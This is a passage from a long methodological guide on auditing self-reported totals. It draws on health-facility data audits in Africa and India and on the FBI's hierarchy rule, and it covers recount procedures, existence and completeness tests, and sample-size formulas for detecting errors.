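For respiratory infections, the median facility had only 73 cases in its registers for every 100 in the database. The district offices had mostly copied the reports correctly, so the difference must have arisen before the reports reached them. O'Hagan and colleagues attribute it to errors in adding up cases at the facilities. Clinic staff count and sum individual cases by hand, whereas the database calculates the district's monthly summaries automatically. More training for district clerks would therefore have done little to correct these figures.

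Most clinics' reports can be inaccurate even when the median ratio is close to 1. At the health centres, the median ratio of registered to reported contraceptive injections was 0.99, but the middle half of the centres ranged from 0.82 to 1.36. At least a quarter of the centres had at least 36% more injections in their registers than in their reports.

### Reading past the abstract in Gombe State

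Bhattacharya, Umar and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of routine facility data for monitoring priority maternal and newborn indicators*, studied health facility data from Gombe State in north-eastern Nigeria. Facility staff there generally fill in 13 paper registers and summarise some of the contents each month for the district office, which enters the summaries into DHIS2. An outside team tallied the antenatal and delivery registers of about 110 facilities for January to June 2017.

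Bhattacharya and colleagues write in their abstract that the reports missed 10% to 60% of the events in the registers. But across all the facilities, the reports agreed with the registers to within 10% on first antenatal visits, deliveries and live births, and were 50% to 60% higher than the registers for deliveries by a skilled birth attendant and for early postnatal care. The omissions were in the 18 referral facilities, which offer specialised care. Those facilities left out more than 10% of first antenatal visits, deliveries and live births, and more than half of the deliveries by a skilled attendant.

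Someone who reads only the abstract might add, say, 30% to every total from Gombe to make up for missing events. That would further inflate the count of skilled deliveries at the smaller clinics, which is already too high.

Facilities counted births well but counted births with a skilled attendant badly, even though these are largely the same births. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that attendance at a facility is easier to tally because it is a well-defined event. A clerk who counts skilled deliveries also has to know who attended each birth and whether that person qualifies as skilled. The study doesn't establish that this judgement caused the errors, but an auditor could sensibly check it first.

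The Gombe team left five smaller facilities out of the antenatal comparison and seven out of the delivery comparison because it could not find their registers on the day. Missing registers therefore reduced the sample in Gombe, whereas the Sierra Leone results include them among the causes of error. Because of this difference, the two results would not be comparable even if the clinics were equally careful.

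Clinic staff in Gombe used their registers to record whether a woman who had just given birth received oxytocin, a drug that prevents heavy bleeding, and whether her baby received essential newborn care. The state's database, DHIS2, included neither item, so the state could not monitor either from its own data.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a report asks for something that the forms below it don't capture properly. Davis, Zalisk and colleagues audited data from community health workers who treat children for malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea in five African countries. While planning the audits, they compared the official indicators with the forms meant to supply the data. In some countries the forms did not accurately capture what the indicators needed, so the aid organisations that ran the programmes had been reporting inaccurate figures. A recount may not reveal this problem, because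 staff can correctly add up a column that doesn't match the indicator. Comparing the forms takes little effort, and an auditor can do it before making any visits.

A single clinic's entry can also distort a state's total. In October 2016, Gombe's database recorded 148,304 women who had received iron and folic acid, compared with 13,905 in September and 17,954 in November. One primary clinic accounted for 90% of the October figure, which is more than 130,000 women and over a third of the state's total for the whole year. The recount could not have caught this entry because it covered only January to June 2017, but a plot of the monthly totals would have made it obvious.

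### Reports that never arrived

A recount checks only submitted reports. If a quarter of a state's clinics submit nothing and the rest report accurately, the recount gives a verification factor of 100%, even though the state's total is about a quarter too low (assuming the non-reporting clinics are as busy as the rest).

Health facilities in Gombe State submitted on average 75% of the monthly reports they owed for July 2016 to June 2017, and many of those reports had gaps. The items that facilities filled in most often, such as antenatal visits and deliveries, had values in at least 52% of the expected reports, while tests for anaemia and for protein in the urine had values in less than 25%. Some gaps may have been real zeros, because the state's database did not distinguish a clinic with no patients from one that had left the box empty.

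To measure missing reports, an office has to know how many it should have received. In Malawi, at least a quarter of the district offices had 116% or more of the reports they expected. O'Hagan and colleagues think these offices had underestimated how many facilities were supposed to report. The number of reporting facilities changed from month to month, and the ministry updated its master list only when donors provided money for it. An office with an outdated list can't reliably calculate what percentage of reports is missing, and it may believe it has them all when several clinics have sent nothing.

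Missing reports can also create a false trend when clinics start sending them. *Optimizing the Health Management Information System in Uttar Pradesh, India*, an account of a new state reporting system by people involved in building it, gives a reporting rate of 49% of facilities in 2014 and consistently over 90% after the system was introduced. If the number of patients at each facility stayed the same and the late joiners were of average size, the state's total would have risen by more than 80% without a single extra patient. (The reporting rate is also a self-report, and it only measures whether a report arrived, not whether it was right.)

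A figure can also change after everyone has reported. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Reproductive and Child Health under National Rural Health Mission* (2017) criticised the health ministry for leaving its national database open to changes. The ministry froze the figures for 2012–13 only on 12 January 2015, more than 21 months after the financial year ended. It froze those for 2015–16 less than five months after that year ended. The auditors also found significant discrepancies between the database and the registers at selected facilities in 14 states. When a database stays open for that long, auditors who check the same clinic in different months may compare its register with different numbers, so they should record the date they copied each figure.

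### One offence per incident

The losses at the clinics came mostly from mistakes, but for decades American police forces left out offences because the reporting rules required it. They sent monthly totals to the FBI through the Summary Reporting System, whose hierarchy rule told them to count only the most serious offence in each incident. The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS2019* (2023) gives the order as murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft without force or a break-in) and motor vehicle theft. If a burglar attacked the householder and drove away in her car, the police reported one aggravated assault, and the national figures omitted the burglary and the car theft.

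The replacement is the National Incident-Based Reporting System, or NIBRS, in which police submit a record for each incident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, a record can include up to ten offences. It also has fields for details missing from the old totals, such as the relationship between victim and offender, the property damaged or drugs seized, and whether bias motivated the offender.

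Analysts can work out what the hierarchy rule used to remove by applying it to full incident records and comparing the totals with and without it. Both totals come from the same incidents, so a change in the amount of crime can't explain the difference. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* used this method on data from 1,131 police agencies for 1991 to 1996. The Texas Department of Public Safety has published a later FBI estimate based on 2014 data. The percentages below show how much higher each count is under NIBRS.

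| Offence, in the order of the rule | 1991–1996 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | no change | not given |
| Rape | about +1% | no change |
| Robbery | about +1% | +0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | about +1% | +0.6% |
| Burglary | −0.5% | +1.0% |
| Larceny | +3.4% | +2.6% |
| Motor vehicle theft | +4.5% | +2.7% |

The largest losses are at the bottom of the list. The rule never removes a murder, because no other offence outranks it, but any of the other six offences can displace a car theft. The FBI estimated an increase of 2.1% for all these offences together.

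Removing the hierarchy rule should not have lowered the burglary count in the 1990s data, because the rule only deletes offences. Something else must have affected the comparison. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2000) investigated differences in the structure of the two systems, inconsistent reporting practices, reporting errors and software errors. Any of these could also have influenced the other percentages, so the +3.4% for larceny may not be entirely due to the hierarchy rule.

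An increase of 2.1% is small, considering how many incidents involve several offences. In the FBI's later table of 6.57 million incidents, 88.4% involved one offence, and the rest contained about 863,000 offences beyond the first in each incident. Keeping only one offence per incident would delete 11.6% of the offences in the table. The effect on the traditional crime totals was much smaller, probably because many of the additional offences were of types that those totals didn't cover.

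The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the studies it reviewed found a significant change in reported crime rates, which is reassuring for anyone tracking whether burglary went up or down. The old system's national totals put the number of burglaries only about 1% too low, but they could not be used to find how often burglars attack the people they find at home, because they never included both a burglary and an assault from the same incident.

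Agencies also had a reason to dislike the better system. The Texas page describes a concern that the public would see the higher counts and blame police leaders. Participation grew from 663 agencies in 1991 to 6,299 in 2014, still only about a third of the country's roughly 19,000 police departments. The estimates come from agencies that had switched, and those that held back may have had more to lose from switching. The Crime in America blog post *Is National FBI Data A Reliable Source For Property Crimes?* claims that the FBI still counts only one crime per incident in its published reports. If so, the extra offences are now in the FBI's files but not in the numbers most people read.

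### Events missing from the source records

None of these comparisons can find an event that nobody wrote down. *Using health management information system data*, a study of births and caesarean sections at 2,425 Ethiopian facilities, took paper registers as its standard but warns that the registers may be incomplete or wrong.

One alternative is to ask the patients. In Gombe, interviewers surveyed households near 79 of the clinics and found 965 women who had given birth in the previous year. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the women's answers with the clinics' reports for three antenatal services and deliveries by a skilled attendant. All four reported figures differed from the survey results by more than 33% and fell outside the survey's margin of error, some above and others below. The survey can also be wrong, since a woman may not remember which tests she had during a pregnancy,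 or know whether the person who delivered her baby counted as skilled.

A better design tests recording and summarising separately. Sharma, Rana and colleagues (2016), in *Quality of Health Management Information System for Maternal & Child Health Care*, interviewed 4,807 women in the areas served by 209 small clinics in the Indian state of Haryana. They compared the women's answers with the midwives' records, which tests whether the midwives had recorded the right services. For some of the women, they then compared the records with the midwives' monthly reports, which tests whether the midwives had summarised the records correctly.

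The separation matters because the errors can cancel out. Suppose midwives gave 100 vaccinations, recorded 80 and reported 100, perhaps because 100 was the target. A survey of mothers would match the report. Only the two-step comparison would show that 20 vaccinations were not recorded and that the report includes 20 without a record.

Loss at this first step varies greatly with the type of event. At the Australian hospitals in Li and colleagues' study, none of the errors that observers saw had an incident report. The worst omissions in Gombe, which were in referral hospitals' reports of skilled deliveries, were far smaller. A birth is hard to overlook and a midwife has no reason to hide it, whereas a medication error can go unnoticed or be concealed. An auditor who has seen good birth statistics from a hospital should not assume that its error statistics are nearly as good.

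### Carelessness or motive

If clerks simply miscount, their reports should be too high about as often as they are too low. The weekly reports in Sierra Leone fit this fairly well. Summed across all facility types, 401 reports were too high, 450 were too low and 878 were accurate. There is little sign that clinics in general were inflating their malaria cases.

The pattern was different in private and non-profit clinics, where 19 of 49 reports were too high and only 6 were too low. Njuguna and colleagues suggest that clinics may over-report because they have to account for the malaria supplies they received. A clinic that has used 60 tests and treatments but recorded 45 patients might find it easier to report 60. They also mention double counting and poor records that force staff to estimate, but they could not tell which of these explanations applied. The sample of private clinics is also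 too small to support a firm conclusion.

Errors in immunisation data from western Uganda were more one-sided. *Factors that affect immunization data quality in Kabarole District, Uganda* reports a mean verification factor of 87% from an audit of 2015 data at 49 health centres. Thirteen centres over-reported and two under-reported. If each inaccurate centre had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. In southern Ethiopia, *Data quality assessment and associated factors in the health management information system* found that 14 of 18 health centres over-reported the number of women who completed four antenatal visits.

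This may well be exaggeration by staff who want to meet a target, but missing register pages produce the same pattern, as does a nurse who vaccinates 40 children on a busy morning, reports all 40 and enters only 30 in the register. In that last case, the error is in the register rather than the report. An auditor could separate these explanations by comparing items that earn the clinic money or praise with items that earn it nothing, recorded in the same register by the same clerk. If reports exceed the register only for the rewarded items, lost pages are an unlikely cause.

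The Malawian data allow a rough version of this comparison. The median facility reported HIV tests accurately but greatly overreported respiratory infections, so the staff can't all have been bad at arithmetic. But each service had its own register and form, and possibly its own staff, and the respiratory register may have been harder to use. Nothing in the study suggests that clinics gained anything by overreporting these infections.

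Evidence on what makes reports accurate is also thin. O'Hagan and colleagues looked for links between data quality and features of the facilities, such as whether they employed a statistical clerk, checked their own figures or used computerised registers. None of these three was significantly associated with accuracy. A supervisory visit in the past six months was associated with less accurate antenatal data, but this is weak evidence because the analysis found only five significant results in 72 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold.

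In Sierra Leone, repeated audits may have made reports more accurate. The share of accurate reports rose by 14.8 percentage points between the first and second rounds, after the ministry widely publicised the first results, and did not change significantly from one round to the next after that. But the ministry also began electronic reporting and regular supervision at about the same time, and there was no comparison group of unaudited districts, so it's hard to tell how much the audits contributed to the improvement.

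### Applying the percentages elsewhere

These percentages are a poor basis for correcting self-reported figures in other fields, because they don't reliably carry over even from one measure to another within a single clinic. A correction based on Malawi's HIV tests would leave the number of respiratory infections unchanged, although the median facility's registers supported only 73% of the reported cases. In Gombe, a correction for skilled deliveries would have to be upward for referral facilities and downward for smaller clinics.

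The studies also measure different things, so averaging their figures would be meaningless. The 80.6% in Sierra Leone is a share of facilities, the 56.3% is a share of weekly reports, and the FBI's 2.1% is an increase in offences. In each study, someone could go back to records more detailed than the total. The studies mostly count events that are frequent and fairly easy to recognise, such as births, malaria tests and stolen cars, so they are a poor guide to events that are rare or whose classification is disputed.

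The choice of sites also affects the results. *Documenting Trends in Malaria Data Reporting Accuracy Using Routine Data Quality Audits* describes audits in Zambia that deliberately include clinics with inconsistent reports, along with some good performers. This is a reasonable way to find problems, but the sample's average doesn't describe Zambian clinics in general. Davis and colleagues usually visited eight facilities per audit and did not intend their samples to be statistically representative. O'Hagan and colleagues excluded private clinics because the ministry did not directly govern them and access was restricted. If private clinics report differently, as the few in Sierra Leone seemed to, the national results omit the data that would be most useful to someone who audits companies.

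Most of these results are also old. The American comparisons use data from the 1990s and 2014, and the hierarchy rule belongs to a system that NIBRS has replaced. Most of the clinic recounts date from 2014 to 2018, although the Zambian audits continued until 2022. By June 2019, all health facilities in Sierra Leone were reporting electronically, which should mean that fewer reports get lost before they reach the database. But it does much less to prevent counting errors if a nurse still has to tally a paper register before typing in the total.

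Even a well-designed recount depends on who is available. In Niger, one of the audits by Davis and colleagues included only 83 of the 146 community health workers in the sample, because the others were ill, had left the programme or were unavailable for other reasons. In Kabarole, the auditors could not calculate a verification factor for two of the 49 health centres because the person with the key to the records was away.

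## Comparing a reported total with its source records

To audit a reported total, the auditor defines exactly what the total is supposed to measure, maps the reporting chain, screens the reported figures in a desk review, secures the records, recounts them at each level, classifies every discrepancy, and finally reports the discrepancies with their likely causes. *Data Quality Audit Tool* (Hardee, 2008) provides guidelines for such audits in programmes against diseases such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the World Health Organization's *Site assessment of data quality* (2020) covers visits to clinics and district offices.

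### Fixing the claim and mapping the chain

"The hospital had 14 medication errors in March" is too vague to check. An error just before midnight on 31 March may appear in the register under 1 April. A nurse and a pharmacist may both have recorded the same error, and some wards may include errors caught before the patient took the drug. The auditor has to decide how to count such cases, and write the rules down, before she opens a register. Otherwise she could end up choosing whichever rules give 14.

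She also needs the definition that was in force when the hospital compiled its report. MEASURE Evaluation, a US-funded project that has used a data-audit tool in scores of countries, describes a country that replaced "4th visit" with "4+ visits" on its antenatal form in April 2015. If a woman came six times, a clerk could count her once under the old heading and three times under the new one. MEASURE Evaluation advises auditors to avoid such transition periods, along with months disrupted by a strike or a contentious election. This is sensible for judging how well a system normally works, but an auditor who has to decide whether the April figure is right must still examine that month.

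To map the chain from source records to reported total, the auditor collects blank and completed copies of every form and notes each point at which someone adds, copies or retypes a number. She can also make a field-survival table at this stage. She should list records outside the chain, such as the pharmacy's log, which she will need later to look for omissions.

### Screening the figures at a desk

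Before visiting anyone, the auditor can look for odd patterns in the reported figures. The thresholds in the first four rows below come from the World Health Organization's *Framework and metrics* (2020).

| Test | Warning sign | Honest process that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing periods | A district received fewer than 90% of its clinics' monthly forms | Nurses were on strike |
| Outliers | A month is at least 3 standard deviations from the mean | A vaccination campaign |
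| Change over time | A district's change since earlier years differs from the national one by 33% or more | A large clinic opened |
| Related totals | More children had a third dose of a vaccine than a first dose | Families moved in after a first dose elsewhere |
| Final digits | Far more than a fifth of totals end in 0 or 5 | Staff vaccinate in groups of ten because a vial holds ten doses |
| Bunching | Many totals are just below a limit and few just above it | Managers take more care near the limit |

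Missing periods are hard to count because a submitted form can still have empty boxes. MEASURE Evaluation found that sites commonly left a box blank when they meant zero. People also enter zeros in place of missing values, and Countdown to 2030, which publishes tools for checking maternal and child health data, tells analysts to look for these. The auditor should count blanks and zeros separately and ask the clinic what they mean.

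A wrong value also increases the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their mean), which weakens the test for outliers. In a series of twelve months, no value can be more than 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, however wrong it is, so the test can only just detect one gross error. If three months contain the same inflated figure, none of them can be more than 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the test detects none of them.

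Countdown to 2030 uses medians instead, which a single extreme value hardly affects. Its limits for an annual total are the median of the preceding three years plus or minus 5 × 1.4826 × MAD, where MAD is the median distance of those three values from their own median. With only three values, these limits can be very narrow. If a district reported 980, 1,000 and 1,010, the MAD is 10 and the limits are 926 and 1,074, so a total 8% above the median would count as an extreme outlier. If two of the three totals are identical, the MAD is zero and any different total counts as an extreme outlier.

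Tests of final digits work because the last digit of a fairly large count should be close to random. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 60 monthly totals end in 0 or 5, when we would expect about 12. The probability of getting more than 20 by chance is below 1%, so someone has probably rounded or estimated the totals. The test is useless for small counts, since the last digit of a one-digit count is the count itself. Another test compares first digits with Benford's law, under which about 30% of the figures in many large collections begin with a 1. This test needs figures that span several powers of ten, which the monthly totals of similar clinics don't.

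Bunching just below a limit is visible only across many organisations. Suppose hospitals are inspected if they report 15 or more errors in a month. In one month, 20 hospitals report 13 errors, 36 report 14, 2 report 15 and 18 report 16. A smooth distribution would have about 19 hospitals each at 14 and 15, so about 17 seem to have moved below the limit. Some may have prevented an error late in the month. Others may have searched for duplicates to delete only after they reached 15. Each deletion may be correct, but hospitals at 13 had no reason to search, so any duplicates are still in their totals.

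Passing these screening tests is weak evidence that a total is accurate, because they mostly compare reported figures with other reported figures. If a clinic omits 30% of all doses from its reports every month, its 900 first doses and 800 third doses become 630 and 560. The ratio between them is still 1.125, the trend is the same, and no month stands out. A manager who copied last year's totals with a few small changes would probably pass too. Screening takes little effort and helps to find gross errors, such as the one clinic's entry that distorted Gombe's total, and to choose which sites to visit, but a clean result is a poor reason to skip a visit.

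### Securing and recounting the records

The World Health Organization advises giving sites several weeks' notice so that the staff who manage the data can be there, but this also gives them time to fill gaps in the register. A reasonable compromise is to announce the date but not reveal which months and events the auditors will check until they arrive.

The auditor should use the report as the organisation originally sent it, because analysts sometimes legitimately adjust the figures afterwards. Countdown to 2030, for example, adjusts totals for clinics that sent no report, using the formula N + N × (1/c − 1) × k. N is the reported total, c is the share of reports that arrived, and k is a guess at how busy the missing clinics were compared with the rest. If N is 900 and c is 0.75, the adjusted total is 900 when k is 0, 1,050 when k is 0.5, and 1,200 when k is 1. An auditor who compared the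 registers with the 1,200 would blame the clinics for 300 events that an analyst had added. Countdown to 2030 asks for an audit trail of such changes, so the original figure should be recoverable.

She then secures the source records by photographing each register page and noting any gaps in the dates or page numbers. For electronic records, she can export the files and calculate a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. Auditors sometimes work remotely, and a guide by the development organisation FHI 360 (2024) has a section on virtual verification. Remote work carries the risk that the clinic chooses which pages to photograph.

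Two people should do the recount, preferably without knowing the reported figure, since someone who expects 14 may stop looking after finding 14. The World Health Organization also suggests that supervisors revisit about 10% of the facilities to check the auditors' results. To check the district's addition, the team at the district office adds up the forms from all the district's clinics, including those outside the sample.

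Skipping a level of records in a comparison can hide errors. Suppose a clinic's register has 80 cases, its monthly form lists 100, and a district clerk mistypes this as 80 in the database. The register and the database agree, although two people have made mistakes. Comparing the register with the form gives 80/100 = 0.8, and comparing the form with the database gives 100/80 = 1.25. These ratios multiply along the chain, so the register-to-database ratio is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

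### The verification factor and errors that cancel

If clinic A reports 100 cases and the recount gives 80, its verification factor is 80/100 = 0.8. If clinic B reports 80 and the recount gives 100, its factor is 1.25. For the district, both numbers are 180 and the factor is exactly 1.0, although both reports are wrong. (The plain average of the two clinics' factors is 1.025, which would suggest slight under-reporting.)

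An average can conceal such errors, so the World Health Organization also recommends publishing the percentages of facilities with an exact match, a factor below 0.90 and a factor above 1.10. Here they are 0%, 50% and 50%. The auditor can also add up the differences, ignoring their signs, which gives 40 cases, or 22% of the reported total.

Errors can also cancel within a clinic, and she has to match individual records to find them. The table shows one possible result of the matching.

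| | Reported | Recounted | Factor | Matched | Reported but no record | Recorded but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| Clinic B | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 74 | 6 | 26 |
| District | 180 | 180 | 1.00 | 149 | 31 | 31 |

The two clinics' totals reveal 40 of the district's 62 errors, and the other 22 appear only when someone matches the records. The most useful statistics are the share of reported cases that have a record and the share of recorded cases that reached the report. Here both are 149 out of 180, or 83%, but in general they differ.

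The factor is also undefined when a clinic reports zero events. If a clinic reports no severe errors but its register contains two, the calculation divides by zero, and a spreadsheet may drop the clinic from the results. This seldom matters in health audits, because the World Health Organization recommends checking events that most facilities report and avoiding infrequent ones. An auditor of safety incidents often has to check rare events, and should report both the clinic's total and the register's total instead of the factor.

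Missing documents can also distort the result. The World Health Organization calculates the factor only for facilities that have both their source records and their reports, so that missing documents aren't mistaken for counting errors. But this means a clinic that miscounted can avoid a bad score if its register is lost. Suppose eight clinics out of ten have a combined factor of 1.0, and the other two, which reported 30% of all cases, can't find their registers. The auditor should report the 1.0 along with the fact that she verified only 70% of the reported total.

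### Existence tests and completeness tests

In an existence test, the auditor starts from the report and looks for the record behind each item. She asks clinic A for the list or tally that produced its 100 cases, draws a sample, and looks up each case in the register. The record must fall within the reporting period, meet the case definition, and not already have been matched to another case. Every case that fails is an overstatement. If the clinic has no list, she can compare only subtotals, such as daily counts, and overcounts and undercounts within a day can still cancel out.

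To test completeness, the auditor works from the records to the total. She draws a sample of events from the register or from evidence outside the reporting chain, such as the pharmacy's log. She decides which events met the definition, preferably before she looks at the report, and then searches for those events in the list behind the total. Any that she can't find are omissions.

She can't save time by doing only the existence test on a larger sample. In the March example, if the register has 20 errors and the form has 14, all 14 will have a register line. Checking all 14 instead of five still won't find the six missing errors, because they aren't on the list she is sampling from. She can find them by sampling from the 20 register lines, though that won't reveal a case that someone invented for the report.

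Accountants call these procedures vouching and tracing, and they choose between them partly by whether the reporter has a reason to overstate or understate the total. A clinic paid for each vaccination has a reason to report too many, so an auditor with little time should start with vouching, which tests existence. A hospital that wants to avoid an inspection has a reason to report too few errors, so tracing, which tests completeness, matters more.

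It is easy to run a cross-check in the wrong direction and miss omitted records. The World Health Organization suggests cross-checks to confirm that information in the laboratory or pharmacy register also reaches the main patient register. But in its checklist, it instructs supervisors to pick ten patients from the outpatient register and look for them in the laboratory register. If the laboratory register has 50 patients and the outpatient register has only 40 of them, all ten will match, whereas ten patients drawn from the laboratory register would typically include two who are missing from the outpatient register.

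The same problem can affect the choice of clinics. The World Health Organization samples only from facilities that report to the ministry, so an auditor can't find a clinic that treats patients but never reports. To find one, the auditor needs an outside list, perhaps of licensed premises or of the national drug store's customers.

Stock records give an independent check on the total. If a clinic started the month with 200 doses of vaccine, received 300 and ended with 140, it used or discarded 360. A report of 380 vaccinated children is hard to believe. A report of 300 may be right, because staff throw away unused doses from opened vials, but this waste also makes exaggeration harder to detect. If the clinic vaccinated 300 children, wasted 60 doses and reported 350 children, the stock records would not contradict it.

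### Finding the likely cause

The auditor then assigns a cause to each discrepancy. The World Health Organization distinguishes arithmetical errors, copying errors, documents that were missing when staff wrote the report, and documents missing at the time of the audit. At district level, it adds clinic reports that arrived after the district had sent its own total. These causes often leave different traces. If every page of the register has the right subtotal but the sum is wrong, the clerk added the subtotals incorrectly. If a form has 54 and the database has 45, someone may have swapped two digits. Such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of 9, although one difference in nine is a multiple of 9 by chance. A date stamp can show that a form arrived late.

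Staff can usually explain a discrepancy, but their explanation is another self-report. If a clerk says that a page was on another ward when she compiled the form, the auditor can check whether the missing cases are all on that page. If the evidence fits several causes, the auditor should record the cause as unknown rather than as "human error", which doesn't help the reader fix the problem.

MEASURE Evaluation found that auditors also tend to overlook problems they see at site after site, perhaps because they come to regard them as normal procedure. An error made at every site distorts a national total more than an isolated one, so the team should agree before the visits how to record common errors.

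The sign of an error in the final report shows its direction, not its severity. A clinic that moves from 20% under-reporting to 20% over-reporting has not improved. MEASURE Evaluation advises comparing the sizes of the errors, without their signs, to judge change over time.

### Rebuilding the lost table

A total can pass all these tests and still leave out information the recipient needs. To check for this, the auditor lists the questions the recipient has to answer, chooses the fields that bear on them, and tabulates the source records by those fields. She then compares her table with the one the recipient received. Unlike a field-survival table, this comparison shows what was lost in a particular month.

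Suppose the hospital told the regional office that 9 of its 14 errors caused no harm, 4 caused low harm and 1 caused severe harm. The auditor reads the nurses' accounts and adds the cause of each error.

| | No harm | Low harm | Severe harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-up between the same two bottles | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Any other cause | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| What the regional office received | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

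The verification factor is 1.0 in every column. But only the rebuilt rows reveal that the bottle mix-ups include the one severe error.

The remedy depends on how the field was lost. If the form had no column for causes, the ministry has to change the form. If it had a column and the quality office left it blank, the office has to fill it in. If nurses never wrote the cause in the register, a better reporting form won't help. The auditor can measure how often this happened by counting the register lines in which each field is empty.

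Rebuilding a table takes judgement, because someone has to sort the nurses' accounts into categories. Two people should do this separately, without seeing the hospital's own codes, and report how often they disagreed. They should also choose the fields beforehand, because anyone who sorts 14 errors by dozens of fields will find some coincidence, such as five errors on a Tuesday. If an unexpected pattern turns up, they can check whether it continues in the April register.

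### When the source record is wrong or missing

An auditor who recounts the register assumes it is correct, but a nurse may have written the wrong dose or nothing at all. Someone may also have altered a record to match the report, which is a risk with AI transcripts as well as paper. The World Health Organization suggests comparing the register with cards that patients keep, on a day when many of them will attend. This can reveal copying errors and some missing visits, but it covers only patients who come back and bring their card. Under the instructions, the auditor skips anyone without a card that day, so the sample probably leaves out many of the people with the worst records.

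To test the recording itself, an observer has to watch the events, keep her own list, and compare it line by line with the register. Li and colleagues did something close to this at the Australian children's hospitals, where staff had reported none of the errors that observers saw. If the hospitals had published a count of reported errors for the doses under observation, it would have been zero, and a recount of the incident reports would have confirmed it. An existence test would have had no reported errors to look up, and a completeness test starting from the incident reports would have found nothing missing.

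An auditor who started from the patients' charts could have found the unreported prescribing errors, as the researchers did. A wrongly measured dose is harder to detect this way, because a nurse who thought she had given 5 mg would have recorded 5 mg in the chart.

If the register is missing, the auditor can partly rebuild it from laboratory, pharmacy and patient records. This gives a minimum number of events, which she should not present as a full recount. She should also record who last had the register and when staff noticed the loss, because a register lost in a flood two years ago is less suspicious than one that disappeared after the clinic heard about the audit.

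Direct observation has its own errors. Staff may take more care when watched, so observers may see fewer mistakes than usual, and observers can misjudge what they see. Observation also can't be done in retrospect. A register that recorded 60% of events during a week of observation in June may have recorded a quite different share in March. Rare events are the hardest to check this way. If a fatal error happens once in 50,000 doses, observers would have to watch ten times as many doses as in the Australian study to expect to see one.

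## How many records to check, and how to estimate what is missing

An auditor can rarely read every record, so she must decide how many to check and how to choose them. The number depends mainly on how rare the errors are. A small sample will usually reveal a fault that affects one record in ten, but to be confident of finding a single false record among a thousand, she has to read nearly all of them.

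### Finding at least one error

Suppose that a share p of the records in a large collection is wrong, and the auditor draws n records at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so the probability that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants this to be no higher than β, the risk she accepts of missing every error. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = β and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

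With an error rate of 1% and β = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so she needs 299 records. Her detection probability, the chance of finding at least one error if 1% of records contain one, is then 95%. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Department of Agriculture's food inspection agency, FSIS, uses the same derivation and gives 2,995 samples for an error rate of 0.1%. For low rates, dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) calls this the Rule of Three.

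A collection can contain errors even if a sample of 299 records has none. At a true error rate of 0.2%, a collection of 100,000 records would contain 200 errors, but she would have only a 45% chance of finding at least one in her sample. If she finds exactly one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.85%, because the sample is too small for a precise estimate. She should therefore decide beforehand whether a single error will lead to a larger sample, a full recount or just a correction.

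In a smaller collection, each record she checks is a noticeable share of the whole. If there are N records and d of them are wrong, a sample of n leaves out any particular wrong record with probability 1 − n/N. Treating the d wrong records as independent, she misses all of them with probability (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use this formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material to check. For N = 1,000, d = 10 and β = 5%, the answer is 259. The formula errs on the high side because it treats the wrong records as independent, when each one left out of the sample leaves slightly fewer places outside it for the others. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the answer is never more than three records too high in the cases relevant to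 nuclear inspections. The exact figures below come from the IPPC's *ISPM 31* (2008), an international standard for inspecting shipments of plants.

| Wrong records among 1,000 | Sample for 95% detection, by the formula | Exact sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 |
| 5 | 451 | 450 |
| 10 | 259 | 258 |
| 20 | 140 | 138 |
| 50 | 59 | 57 |

In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest correct most of the excess by replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2, which gives 258 for ten errors.

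For a given error rate, the number of records an auditor needs to check depends little on the size of the collection. At a 1% error rate, the auditor needs to check 258 records out of 1,000 or 294 out of 10,000. A fixed percentage, such as 2% of the records, is therefore a bad rule. In IPPC's example, where 10% of the items in each shipment are infested, a 2% sample has a 19% chance of detecting the infestation in a shipment of 100 items and a 99.8% chance in a shipment of 3,000. Rivest makes the same objection to laws that require officials to audit 1% of election precincts.

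The auditor also has to choose d, and it is better to base it on consequences than on a round percentage. In an election audit, d can be the smallest number of falsified precincts that would change the winner. Rivest considers a county with 400 equal precincts and a winning margin of 1%, which equals the votes of four whole precincts. He assumes nobody would dare to switch more than 20% of a precinct's votes, which would change the margin there by 40 percentage points. Changing the winner would therefore require falsifying 4/0.4 = 10 precincts, and officials need to check 103 precincts. An auditor of a safety report can similarly ask how many incidents a hospital would have to hide to stay below the limit for an inspection.

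### Errors that the checker doesn't recognise

Both formulas assume that the auditor recognises every error she looks at, as Aslam and colleagues state explicitly. If she recognises only a share e of them, the formula for a large collection becomes n = ln(β) / ln(1 − ep). At an error rate of 1%, she needs to check 373 records if she recognises 80% of errors and 598 if she recognises half, according to IPPC's tables.

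*Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* (Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues, 2012) gives some evidence on e from a comparison of patients' treatment cards with registers at HIV clinics. Supervisors who checked every record found 210 wrong outcomes among 16,561 patients. In 58% of these cases, both the card and the register were wrong, often because a patient had stopped coming and nobody had updated either. An auditor who only looked for differences between the two could miss all of these cases, in which case she would recognise 42% of the errors and need to check 712 records instead of 299.

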